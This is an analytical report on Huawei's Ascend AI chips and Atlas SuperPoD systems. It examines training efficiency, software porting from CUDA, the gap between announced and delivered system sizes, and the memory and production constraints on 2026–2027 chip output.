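Huawei's claims about training depend mostly on MFU, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model. Suppose that in a 10-second training step, the chips calculate for 6 seconds at half their peak speed, then wait 4 seconds for data from other chips. The MFU is 6 ÷ 10 × 50%, or 30%. If engineers can avoid half of the waiting by sending data during the calculation, the step takes 8 seconds and the MFU rises to 37.5%. With no waiting, it would be 50%. A faster network can't raise it further, because the rest of the loss happens inside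 the chips.

In an example from September 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues at Huawei and Zhejiang University trained a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters on all 384 chips of an Atlas 900 A3 (*HyperParallel-FSDP*, 2026). The system processed 421,400 tokens a second with an MFU of 19.1%. The chips spent 65.1% of the time calculating, 31.4% waiting for communication, and 3.5% idle for other reasons.

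So almost a third of the time was lost to communication inside a single SuperPoD, the problem that SuperPoDs are supposed to solve. Traffic to and from experts accounted for most of this, taking up 19.5% of the total time. In the Huawei model that Liao and colleagues used to design UB-Mesh, expert traffic was only 1.5% of the data. One figure is a share of time and the other a share of data, but they suggest that a network designed around the older model may perform less well with newer ones.

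Even without any waiting for communication, the MFU would have risen only to about 28%, so communication wasn't the main reason it was low. Part of the remaining loss came from a deliberate choice to save memory. The chips discarded intermediate results in 47 of the model's 51 layers and recalculated them later, and MFU normally doesn't count repeated work. The figures come from just 21 steps, or less than three minutes of training, so they show that the model can train at this speed but not how long it can keep doing so.

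Better software can raise MFU on the same hardware. In another test, Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, first with a standard training system and then with their own. MFU rose from 35.65% to 48.02%. They ran each system only once, but for 1,000 steps.

These measurements cast doubt on David Wang's simulated 2.75-fold gain in MFU for 100,000 chips as a general promise. No third party has verified the figure, as 林 notes in *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程*. A gain that large requires a low starting point, because any cluster with an MFU above 36% would end up above 100%. If the simulated SuperPoDs reached the 19.1% that Sun and colleagues measured, the conventional cluster's MFU was only about 7%, and if they reached 48%, it was about 17%. Perhaps a conventional cluster of 100,000 chips would do that badly with a huge mixture-of-experts model and unsuitable software,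 but a buyer with a well-tuned cluster would probably gain much less.

Huawei's other headline figure, 4.91 million tokens a second in training, is a projection for the full Atlas 950. It works out to about 600 tokens a second for each of the 8,192 chips. The older 910C processed about 1,100 tokens a second per chip in the 505-billion-parameter test and over 5,300 in the 7-billion-parameter test, so the projection means little without knowing which model it is for.

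A training speed of 4.91 million tokens a second is at least plausible. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to run the model forward and four to work out the corrections. For a model like V4-Pro, with 49 billion parameters in use, that speed would take 1.44 exaFLOPS. This is 18% of the Atlas 950's announced FP8 peak, slightly below the MFU that Sun and colleagues measured. It would be 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is harder to reach but not absurd. A model using 200 billion parameters per token would need 72% of the peak even in FP8, which is very hard to believe.

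### Can it train for 40 days?

TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) describes a five-level recovery mechanism "designed to" sustain training on the service for 40 days and to restore operations within 10 minutes of a failure. These figures are design targets. The service opened to Chinese customers on 30 September, so a customer could have completed a 40-day run by December, but Huawei has apparently not published one.

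"Sustain" must allow for some failures, since Huawei also gives a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. If a large cluster failed eight times a day, as Meta's did when it trained Llama 3.1, recovery would take up to 80 minutes a day, or 5.6% of the time. The cluster would also have to repeat any work done since it last saved the model. If it saved every half hour, it would lose another 15 minutes per failure on average, or two hours a day. How often the system fails and how often it saves therefore matter more than the 40 days, but Huawei's announcement, as reported, includes neither figure.

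The company also says better scheduling, caching and algorithms raise the service's token throughput by 20% over its previous infrastructure. That would be a small gain for a new generation of chips, so the figure probably reflects the software alone.

### Which models started out on Ascend?

Running a finished model on a new chip is much easier than training one there. For inference, engineers can tune the software to one model and check its answers against the original. Training needs more kinds of operations, keeps far more data in memory, and can go wrong slowly over weeks.

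As 杨 reported for DoNews, Wang said in September that developers had trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend, though he didn't name them. He also called Ascend the only Chinese platform that supports pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Huawei trained its own Pangu models on Ascend. The largest that Zuo and colleagues list, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters, about as many as DeepSeek-R1, so training a large model on Ascend is possible.

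Huawei Cloud serves the better-known DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models on Ascend, which shows that they run there, but not that they were trained there. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Zhang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* that it was fully compatible with SuperPoDs based on the Ascend 950 and the older A3 generation. This means that customers can run V4 on those systems, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained it on them.

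钟新龙, an analyst at a Chinese government-linked research institute, told 科技日报 that moving inference to Chinese chips could free some high-end computing power for developing the next frontier models. This makes sense only if the best Chinese developers still prefer other chips for at least some of that development.

### What it takes to move code from CUDA

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that lets them request a matrix multiplication without knowing how a chip performs it. On Nvidia hardware, CUDA carries out the request. On Ascend, an add-on called torch_npu passes it to CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. CANN contains a library of kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, and a compiler that can combine many operations into one batch of work. It also has a runtime that controls the chip and a library for communication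 between chips.

A simple PyTorch program may need few changes. But if it needs a kernel that CANN lacks, or one that a developer wrote by hand for Nvidia's chips, someone has to write a new kernel or accept a slower alternative.

Huawei has opened CANN's development to outsiders, and Wang said that they now make up 61% of its developers, with more than 5,200 people active each month. Ascend has also become the first Chinese platform that users can install directly from PyTorch's website. Both changes improve access, but the developer figures don't measure how much of the software works, which matters more to a developer with a deadline.

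*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the best independent account of how well Huawei's linked systems run real models. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, moved two jobs to a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade other models' answers, and the other used a version that can also read images. Both worked only after 12 changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, the serving software. The second job matched or beat its reference results in tests.

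Some of the faults were obvious, such as crashes on the first real request after a normal start. A more dangerous fault silently corrupted the model's output when Yu split the model into two stages. Yu had to turn off several features meant to increase speed. Under sustained load, the chips also produced occasional memory errors that crashed the service, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if it had stopped.

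Yu's system also performed poorly. Its total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests, and at six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. Zuo and colleagues had 96 requests running on every decode chip. The models, software and number of chips differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse Yu's system was, but it does suggest that Huawei's engineers can get far more out of Ascend than an outside team with the public tools.

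Yu acknowledges that the study covers only one server, one series of software versions, and two models that use the least mature parts of the system. An ordinary model would probably have caused less trouble, and later software versions may have fixed several of the faults. The findings also all concern older chips. Yu concludes that engineers' time can matter more to a buyer than the price of the hardware, which seems likely to hold true for longer than the other findings.

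Code can also run correctly on Ascend and still waste much of the machine's capacity. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with PyTorch's standard method for dividing it among chips, most of the exchanges used blocks of data that didn't line up with 512-byte boundaries, and those blocks moved at half the speed of aligned ones. A developer used to CUDA would notice only that the program was slow. The researchers' own system avoided this and other problems, and cut the time per step by 29.7%.

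DeepSeek's release should make the move cheaper, at least for inference. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) writes that most serving software had been built around CUDA, which left the Ascend side to do slow and costly adaptation by itself. Other companies can now copy code that has handled real traffic, but according to 钟新龙, DeepSeek has not fully released the distributed cache, the software that coordinates prefill and decode, or the part that balances work between copies of a model. The cache supplied 97.2% of the input in DeepSeek's own figures, so a company that installs the public code is unlikely to match them.

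AI may take over some of the remaining work. *AscendGYM* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is a benchmark for AI agents that try to speed up existing Ascend kernels. It takes its test cases from real training and inference jobs and scores each agent on the speed it gains relative to the tokens it uses. If agents become good at this, Nvidia's software lead will matter less, because much of it consists of kernels that people spent years tuning. But the same agents can also tune Nvidia's kernels.

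## Is the system being delivered the one that was announced?

Huawei appears to be delivering the Atlas 950 on time, but at an eighth of the size it announced. The largest version it has shown in public or listed on its product page has 1,024 chips instead of 8,192. Huawei hasn't withdrawn the larger version, which it promised for the fourth quarter of 2026, so it has until the end of December to deliver it on time.

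### From announcement to commercial use

Xu said on 18 September 2025 that the Atlas 950 would be available in the fourth quarter of 2026. The next day, the head of Huawei's cloud business promised that the CloudMatrix cloud service would grow from 384 linked chips to 8,192 (Huawei, 2025), matching the Atlas 950. The Atlas 950's planned size hadn't changed by the Barcelona fair in March 2026, when Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* still described the full layout of 160 cabinets.

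Huawei showed a smaller system on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026) describes it as a cluster of 1,024 chips, and 陶 counted 16 processor cabinets. The row had 20 cabinets, so the other four were probably for communications. If so, Huawei exhibited exactly one-eighth of the announced system, including a proportional share of the network.

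*首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026) reported that David Wang said on 17 September that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale. That was two weeks before the promised quarter began. But "at scale" is vague, and Wang doesn't seem to have said how many chips each system had.

董's *华为全联接大会* (2026) reported that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the new systems, but this is almost certainly a mistake. 黄 and TechNode both give that number for the older Ascend 910C systems, of which Huawei already had more than 750 in July. A thousand Atlas 950s with 1,024 chips each would also need over a million chips, and Huawei shipped only about 812,000 AI accelerator cards of all kinds in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

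The launch came later outside China. At a trade fair near Johannesburg at the end of October, a Huawei solution architect said the new Atlas line, led by the Atlas 950, would launch towards the end of the year (Gibson, 2026, *Huawei shakes up AI with new server architecture*). That timing is compatible with earlier sales in China. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers only around the start of December.

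Xu promised that the full Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the Atlas 900 A3 and run them 26.5 times as fast. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the 1,024-chip version would be only about 2.1 times as fast in training and 3.3 times as fast in inference. Since the full system has 21 times as many chips as the A3, Xu's figures also imply that each 950DT trains models about 20% more slowly than a 910C. This is plausible, because the 950DT has less 16-bit computing power.

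### Is 1,024 chips the limit?

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) that the next generation raises the maximum number of chips in a SuperPoD from 1,024 to 4,096. But in the trade press, 陶 wrote in August that the Shanghai machine could grow to 8,192 chips. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) repeated that figure in October, although the machine Huawei was preparing for a conference in Jinan again had 16 cabinets and 1,024 chips.

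腾讯科技 reconciles the two numbers by calling 8,192 the full configuration and 1,024 the size of the machine on display. That is reasonable, but none of these reports describes a working system with more than 1,024 chips, and nobody else appears to have reported one. Huawei's product page also lists no more than 16 cabinets.

Other evidence suggests that Huawei has no larger Atlas 950 in regular use. *华为发布业内首个基于NPO的超节点昇腾960超节点，明年三季度上市* (Li Na, 2026) described the 4,096-chip successor as the largest SuperPoD in the industry when Wang presented it. An Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips would be twice as large. The description is loose, since it also leaves out Google's 9,216-chip pods, but Huawei would be unlikely to overlook its own machine.

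The air-cooled Atlas 850E has a similar gap. Huawei said in Barcelona that it could grow to 1,024 chips, but in Shanghai the figure for commercial deployment was 96, according to Li Na (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*. For both machines, "up to" seems to describe the network's design limit, and the largest version on offer is around a tenth of that.

A limit of 1,024 would also fit the UB-Mesh design, because the Shanghai machine is the size of one of the design's eight groups. Huawei would have to join the groups to make the Atlas 950 as large as it announced, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

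Most likely, 8,192 is the design limit and 1,024 is the largest standard product. Huawei may have built a larger system for a customer who wants no publicity, or may still deliver one before the end of the year.

### What are the 256 terabytes?

Huawei advertised 1 exaFLOPS of FP8 computing power for the Shanghai machine, which is about what 1,024 chips provide at 1 petaFLOPS each. The advertised 256 terabytes of shared memory is harder to explain. It works out to 256 gigabytes per chip, but Xu announced only 144 gigabytes of HBM for each 950DT, and the product page now lists 96.

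The memory attached to the CPUs could make up the difference. Each cabinet has 16 CPUs, so the machine has 256. If each NPU has 144 gigabytes of HBM, the CPUs would have to supply 112 terabytes, or 448 gigabytes each. If each NPU has 96 gigabytes, they would have to supply 160 terabytes, or 640 gigabytes each. Both amounts are feasible, because Huawei's TaiShan 950 has 1.5 terabytes for each processor. The CPUs could also supply all 256 terabytes, at 1 terabyte each. Huawei doesn't seem to have published how much memory it fits to them, so this calculation can't show which HBM figure is correct.

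The 256 terabytes are better explained as the limit of a 48-bit address than as installed memory. In the July report, Li Na calls them an address space (编址空间).

The upgraded TaiShan 950 supports this reading. According to newswit, it links up to 4,096 nodes and has a memory pool of up to 256 terabytes. The earlier version had 48 terabytes in 16 nodes, or 3 terabytes per node. If the 256 terabytes were all the memory in 4,096 nodes, each node would have 64 gigabytes, which is implausibly little for a server of this kind. The figure is therefore probably an addressing limit too.

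At the listed specification, a buyer of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD gets 98 terabytes of HBM and an undisclosed amount of CPU memory. Jin and others who credited the machine with "256 TB of unified memory" were therefore probably wrong to imply that a buyer gets that much.

### Did Huawei shrink the Atlas 960 too?

In the 2025 speech, Xu also announced the next machine, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD. It was to have up to 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets, cover 2,200 square metres and arrive in the fourth quarter of 2027. The machine that Wang presented a year later has up to 4,096 chips, 74% fewer.

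Huawei's English announcement calls this machine the Atlas 960E. The Chinese text, which appears in DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点*, calls it the Ascend 960 SuperPoD and gives the same specifications, so the two names clearly refer to one machine, not to an original and a smaller model sold beside it. The "E" doesn't stand for air cooling either, as the Atlas 850E might suggest, since the 960E is fully liquid-cooled.

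The system being delivered seems to be a different design from the one Xu announced. Xu's version had 176 processor cabinets, which works out to 88 chips in each. Huawei can't have reached 4,096 chips just by leaving out some of those cabinets, because 4,096 is divisible by 64, the number of chips in an Atlas 950 cabinet, but not by 88.

Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, reported in September that the new system had 15,488 chips, but also that one SuperPoD could connect up to 4,000. The larger figure, the number of cabinets and the floor area all match those in Xu's speech from the year before, so Jin probably mixed the old plan with the new one. Huawei doesn't appear to have said whether it still plans to build the larger machine.

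| System | Chips | FP8 exaFLOPS | HBM (TB) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, as announced in 2025 | 8,192 | 8 | 1,180 | Planned for Q4 2026 |
| Atlas 950, 16 cabinets | 1,024 | 1 | 98, as now listed | In commercial use, probably at this size |
| Atlas 960, as announced in 2025 | 15,488 | 30 | 4,460 | Planned for Q4 2027 |
| Atlas 960E, as announced in 2026 | 4,096 | 8 | 1,180 | Planned for Q3 or Q4 2027 |

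The HBM figure for the 960E is based on an assumed 288 gigabytes per chip, the capacity that ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives for the Ascend 960DT. The figure agrees with TechNode's reported total of 1 petabyte, which is rounded.

The 960E matches the announced Atlas 950 in computing power and memory but has less interconnect bandwidth. Forrester lists 2.2 terabytes a second for each Ascend 960, so 4,096 of them would have a total of about 9 petabytes a second, compared with 16.4 for the full Atlas 950.

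### Why build smaller machines?

三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), from a Taiwanese broadcaster, reports that outside experts attribute the smaller 960 to limits on chip production and HBM supply. Huawei's chips are scarce, but splitting them into smaller machines doesn't save any. Eight 1,024-chip Atlas 950s need as many chips as one with 8,192, and the 960E needs about as much HBM per exaFLOPS as the larger Atlas 960 would have.

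Scarcity could still matter indirectly. A full Atlas 950 would need a number of AI cards equal to about 1% of Huawei's 2025 shipments. If many customers are waiting, Huawei may prefer to supply eight of them with smaller machines rather than one with a full system. Few of those customers would have a site ready for a full system, which draws nearly 13 megawatts.

Hardware failures are another reason to keep systems small. ChinaTechNews gives an average of 300 hours between failures for a system with about 1,000 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a system with 8,192 would have one about every 37 hours. A 40-day training run would then have about 26 failures instead of 3. Eight smaller machines would have as many failures in total, but if they were doing separate jobs, each failure would disturb at most 1,024 chips. In a single large system, a failure could also stall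 chips that were waiting for the failed chip's memory.

Huawei may also have found that larger SuperPoDs add little speed. The simulation behind Wang's 2.75-fold gain in utilisation used SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips. According to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), Yang Chaobin, who runs Huawei's telecom and computing business, said at the same conference that UnifiedBus raises utilisation in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, a 1.75-fold gain. A 2.75-fold gain from 20% would give 55%, so the two executives were either using different baselines or contradicting each other.

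Huawei hasn't published the comparison between SuperPoDs of 4,096 and 15,488 chips that a customer would need to judge the change. But in earlier simulations of UB-Mesh, its engineers found that more bandwidth between cabinets made little difference to training. If that holds for the newer chips, joining several medium-sized SuperPoDs over a slower network would reduce speed only slightly and make faults easier to contain. This seems a better explanation for the smaller 960 than a shortage of HBM.

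### The next chip comes early

Huawei has moved the Ascend 960DT, its next chip for training and decode, from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, and several Chinese reports describe this as nine months early. Li Na writes that the 960DT will be on the market in the first quarter, but 李 writes only that it will be ready, which could mean a longer wait for customers. The 960PR is to follow in the third quarter.

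The SuperPoD's release has been brought forward much less than the chip's. Amprazis (2026), in *Η Huawei παρουσίασε το Atlas 960E, ένα AI SuperPoD*, expects the 960E in the third quarter of 2027, and Li Na gives the same date for the liquid-cooled system, but 董 reports an air-cooled version in the third quarter and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. The liquid-cooled machine is therefore either one quarter ahead of Xu's original schedule or on it, with about a quarter of the chips originally announced.

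The new schedule also makes a full Atlas 950 harder to sell. Xu had planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, so its successor could follow just one quarter later. A customer who wants 8 exaFLOPS in a single SuperPoD could wait until the second half of 2027 and get that performance from half as many chips.

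## How many can Huawei make, and who gets them first?

Huawei made roughly 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and may make 1.5 million in 2026. But only about 320,000 of the 2026 chips are likely to be 950DTs, the version the Atlas 950 needs, enough for 39 systems of the announced size. According to 华尔街见闻, Eric Xu said at Huawei's September conference that the company had no plan for a general push abroad while it fell so far short of demand in China.

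### What limits output?

To finish an Ascend chip, Huawei needs processor dies, memory, and a package that joins them. Memory is currently the scarcest.

SMIC's factories are probably less of a limit than their reputation suggests. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* estimated in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 on its 7 nm and better processes, rising to 80,000 in 2027. A standard wafer fits about 143 Ascend 950 dies. If 35% work, as in Epoch AI's example, each wafer supplies about 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's capacity. Even at half that yield, SMIC could make enough dies.

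However, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has said that China's advanced factories can't supply both phones and AI chips, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Yu may well be right about the newest process, because the 60,000 wafers cover several processes, while the Ascend 950 needs N+3, which Huawei also uses for phones. A wafer that yields 25 Ascend chips could instead yield about 320 phone processors, so each Ascend 950 takes up capacity that could make about 13 phone processors. Other companies also want wafers, including Cambricon, a Chinese rival that depends on SMIC too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

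Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend processors, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If Huawei had ordered more wafers in September 2026, after seeing strong demand, it would have had the extra chips in about May 2027.

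HBM is harder to get. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack of memory dies. If each layer succeeds 97% of the time, 78% of eight-layer stacks work but only 69% of twelve-layer ones. Epoch AI thinks the 96-gigabyte 950DT has four stacks of eight layers, or 32 memory dies. The 144-gigabyte version that Xu announced would need four stacks of twelve, or 48 dies. Huawei is probably selling the smaller version because it can make at least 50% more of them from the same supply of memory dies.

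Huawei designs its own memory but has said little about where it is made. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei developed it with CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, make the 950DT's memory, and that CXMT could also supply the slower type in the 950PR. CXMT is therefore the most likely manufacturer, but the evidence is indirect.

Packaging makes the memory shortage worse. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, so Huawei needs memory for 125 chips to get 100 working ones. China has long experience in packaging, which Epoch AI counts among the country's strengths. But the next Ascend chip will need more silicon in each package, so Huawei will lose more when a package fails.

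### Where the estimates come from

The estimates for 2025 agree closely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 shipped, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. IDC counted 812,000 cards shipped in China. Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data, so the three estimates are not fully independent, but IDC's count makes a large error less likely.

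The 2025 total is a poor guide to how much Chinese factories can make, because Huawei was using up foreign parts. The Decoder reports that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold only 907,000 of those chips by the end of March 2026.

For 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support:

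| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's 910C estimate, for example, starts with the about 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of that memory, or 166 million gigabytes, and had used about 122 million gigabytes by the end of 2025, including packaging losses. The remainder would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 would have left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000.

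The smuggling estimates are much weaker. Epoch AI looked for unusual revenue growth at two distributors of Samsung's memory and estimated how much memory the extra revenue represented, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

The 950PR accounts for half of the total, and its figure is a reported Huawei target rather than an estimate of what suppliers can deliver. Xu said in September that the number of 950PRs on the market was still fairly small. If Huawei makes only half of the planned 950PRs in 2026, its total output will be about 1.1 million chips.

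Expected revenue also suggests that 1.5 million may be too high. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. The planned 750,000 950PRs would bring in $6.5 billion at their price early in the year, about 60,000 yuan ($8,600) each. The 950DTs would add $6.4 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. The total is almost $13 billion before counting any 910Cs. But this comparison is rough, because Huawei also keeps chips for its own data centres.

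Huawei's target of 1.5 million chips is nearly double an earlier one. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in 2025 that Huawei would produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those already in stock. The 910C and the 950 have two processor dies each, so that is enough for about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI cites a later Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The difference of about 700,000 is close to the planned output of the 950PR, which needs no HBM, so Huawei may have raised its target by adding that chip.

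Nvidia's lead is much larger in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. It also converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. On this measure, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

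This measure is somewhat unfair to Huawei's newer chips. Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 in a 16-bit format, because the 910C can't calculate in FP8, and counts it as about 0.76 of an H100. It compares the 950 with the H100 in FP8 and counts it as about 0.5. Huawei's output therefore seems to shrink when it makes a 950 instead of a 910C, even if customers running models in FP8 are better off.

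### Will there be more in 2027?

Huawei's domestic HBM supply would rise about 3.3-fold in 2027, according to a rough estimate based on Epoch AI's inputs. In those inputs, CXMT starts 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027, and a wafer takes five months to end up in a finished chip. If CXMT expands steadily between those dates, about 3.5 times as many of its wafers will go into chips in 2027 as in 2026. Huawei's supply would grow slightly less because Epoch AI expects its share of those wafers to fall from 75% to 70% as other Chinese chip designers compete for memory.

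That would be enough for around 800,000 950DTs. But Huawei also plans to release the 960DT early in 2027, and that chip needs three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte 950DT. If all the HBM went into 960DTs, Huawei could make only about 270,000. Another 750,000 chips without HBM would bring the total to between 1.0 and 1.6 million. So output might hardly grow, because the foreign stockpile used to make the 910C will be gone. Better yields or more smuggled memory would raise these figures, but both are hard to predict.

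*China's AI chip deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic still. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which puts Nvidia's total output at about 25 times Huawei's. It fits better with Epoch AI's estimate of an almost 200-fold gap if Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

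### How many systems could Huawei build?

The table shows how many complete systems each supply of chips could fill, without allowing for spares.

| Supply of chips | Full SuperPoDs (8,192 chips) | Shanghai version (1,024 chips) | SuperClusters (524,288 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 950DTs, estimated for 2026 | 39 | 312 | 0.6 |
| 800,000 950DTs, possible in 2027 | 98 | 781 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 million, all Ascend chips in 2026 | 183 | 1,465 | 2.9 |

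The last row is only for comparison, because Huawei designed the Atlas 950 around the 950DT. A single SuperCluster would need 64% more 950DTs than Huawei is likely to make in 2026. At the September conference, Xu said Huawei was already deploying and testing a cluster on the scale of 256,000 cards. If those cards are all 950DTs, the cluster would take 80% of the year's estimated output. The cluster may be only partly filled or include other chips, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too low.

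Customers may receive few of the 950DTs in 2026. Xu said that SuperPoDs with this chip were still being tested and that Huawei would supply them in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Yet David Wang said at the same conference that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale. Both statements can be true if the systems in use had 950PRs, which Huawei released first. In that case, the Atlas 950 that Huawei announced with 950DTs was not yet in general commercial use in September, even at the smaller size.

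### Who wants them in China?

DeepSeek alone could take half of the year's 950DTs. It plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. That is enough for 156 systems of the size shown in Shanghai.

Other labs may want as many. Heng Liao, chief scientist at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, expects six or seven Chinese labs to be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and thinks each will need a cluster of around 200,000 chips. Six such clusters would take 1.2 million chips, slightly more than all the 950DTs Huawei seems likely to make in 2026 and 2027. Liao is forecasting demand for his own company's chips, but DeepSeek's plan is already close to that scale.

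Huawei's older chips are in demand too. It has deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with the 910C. If all were full size, they would contain about 384,000 chips, or 42% of the 910Cs sold by March. By August the 910C had sold out in China (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, DIGITIMES). Epoch AI's figures suggest that Huawei had made about 610,000 by the end of 2025. This helps explain the shortage, since Huawei may then have sold nearly 300,000 of its estimated 2026 output of 430,000 in the first three months of the year.

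Prices have risen sharply. The Straits Times says that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. 虎嗅网 cites Reuters as reporting that sellers' quotes for 950DT cards rose by 20% to 50% in two months. The figures may differ because they cover different periods, or because one is Huawei's own price and the other is based on sellers' provisional quotes. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Reuters attributes the increases mainly to the cost of HBM, but customers' willingness to pay them is also evidence of a shortage.

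A 60% price rise could remove one of the 950DT's few advantages over Nvidia's chips. If Epoch AI's assumed $20,000 was the price before the rise, the chip now costs $32,000. Matching the memory bandwidth of one $40,000 B300 takes two 950DTs, which would cost $64,000.

### Does Huawei outsell Nvidia in China?

Xu said in September that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei can count. Xu gave no market share figure and admitted that Nvidia's sales there are hard to measure.

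The claim is plausible for 2026 but would have been wrong for 2025. That year, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI cards in China, or 55% of the market, while Huawei had 20%, according to IDC figures in 腾讯科技. Nvidia's legal sales there have since collapsed. Its licensed shipments of one older chip, the H200, brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or less than $890 million. Huawei's expected $12 billion for the year averages $3 billion a quarter.

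But Chinese companies still own the Nvidia chips they bought earlier, and The Straits Times reports that smugglers bring in modest numbers of newer ones. It also says leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia to train their models. Huawei may therefore lead in current sales without supplying most of the computing power in use.

### What Huawei keeps for itself

Huawei is a major user of its own chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They used the number and size of the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then inferred which chips were probably in each building from Huawei's sales about four months before the building opened.

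Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger is running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese data centres they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it. But Horinger has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026 would provide only about three-quarters of Colossus 2's computing power.

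Horinger is short of chips rather than space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) cites a report that about 24% of the racks in the surrounding district are empty. A fourth AI building should open around the end of December. The next one, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950 cards, will probably not open until early 2028.

### Is there anything left to export?

Xu said that Huawei had tested and supplied Ascend systems in a few countries that needed them badly, but only in very small quantities. Xu also expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand only around 2029, and perhaps later in China, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长* (2026). If Huawei keeps putting Chinese customers first, large exports are unlikely before the end of the decade.

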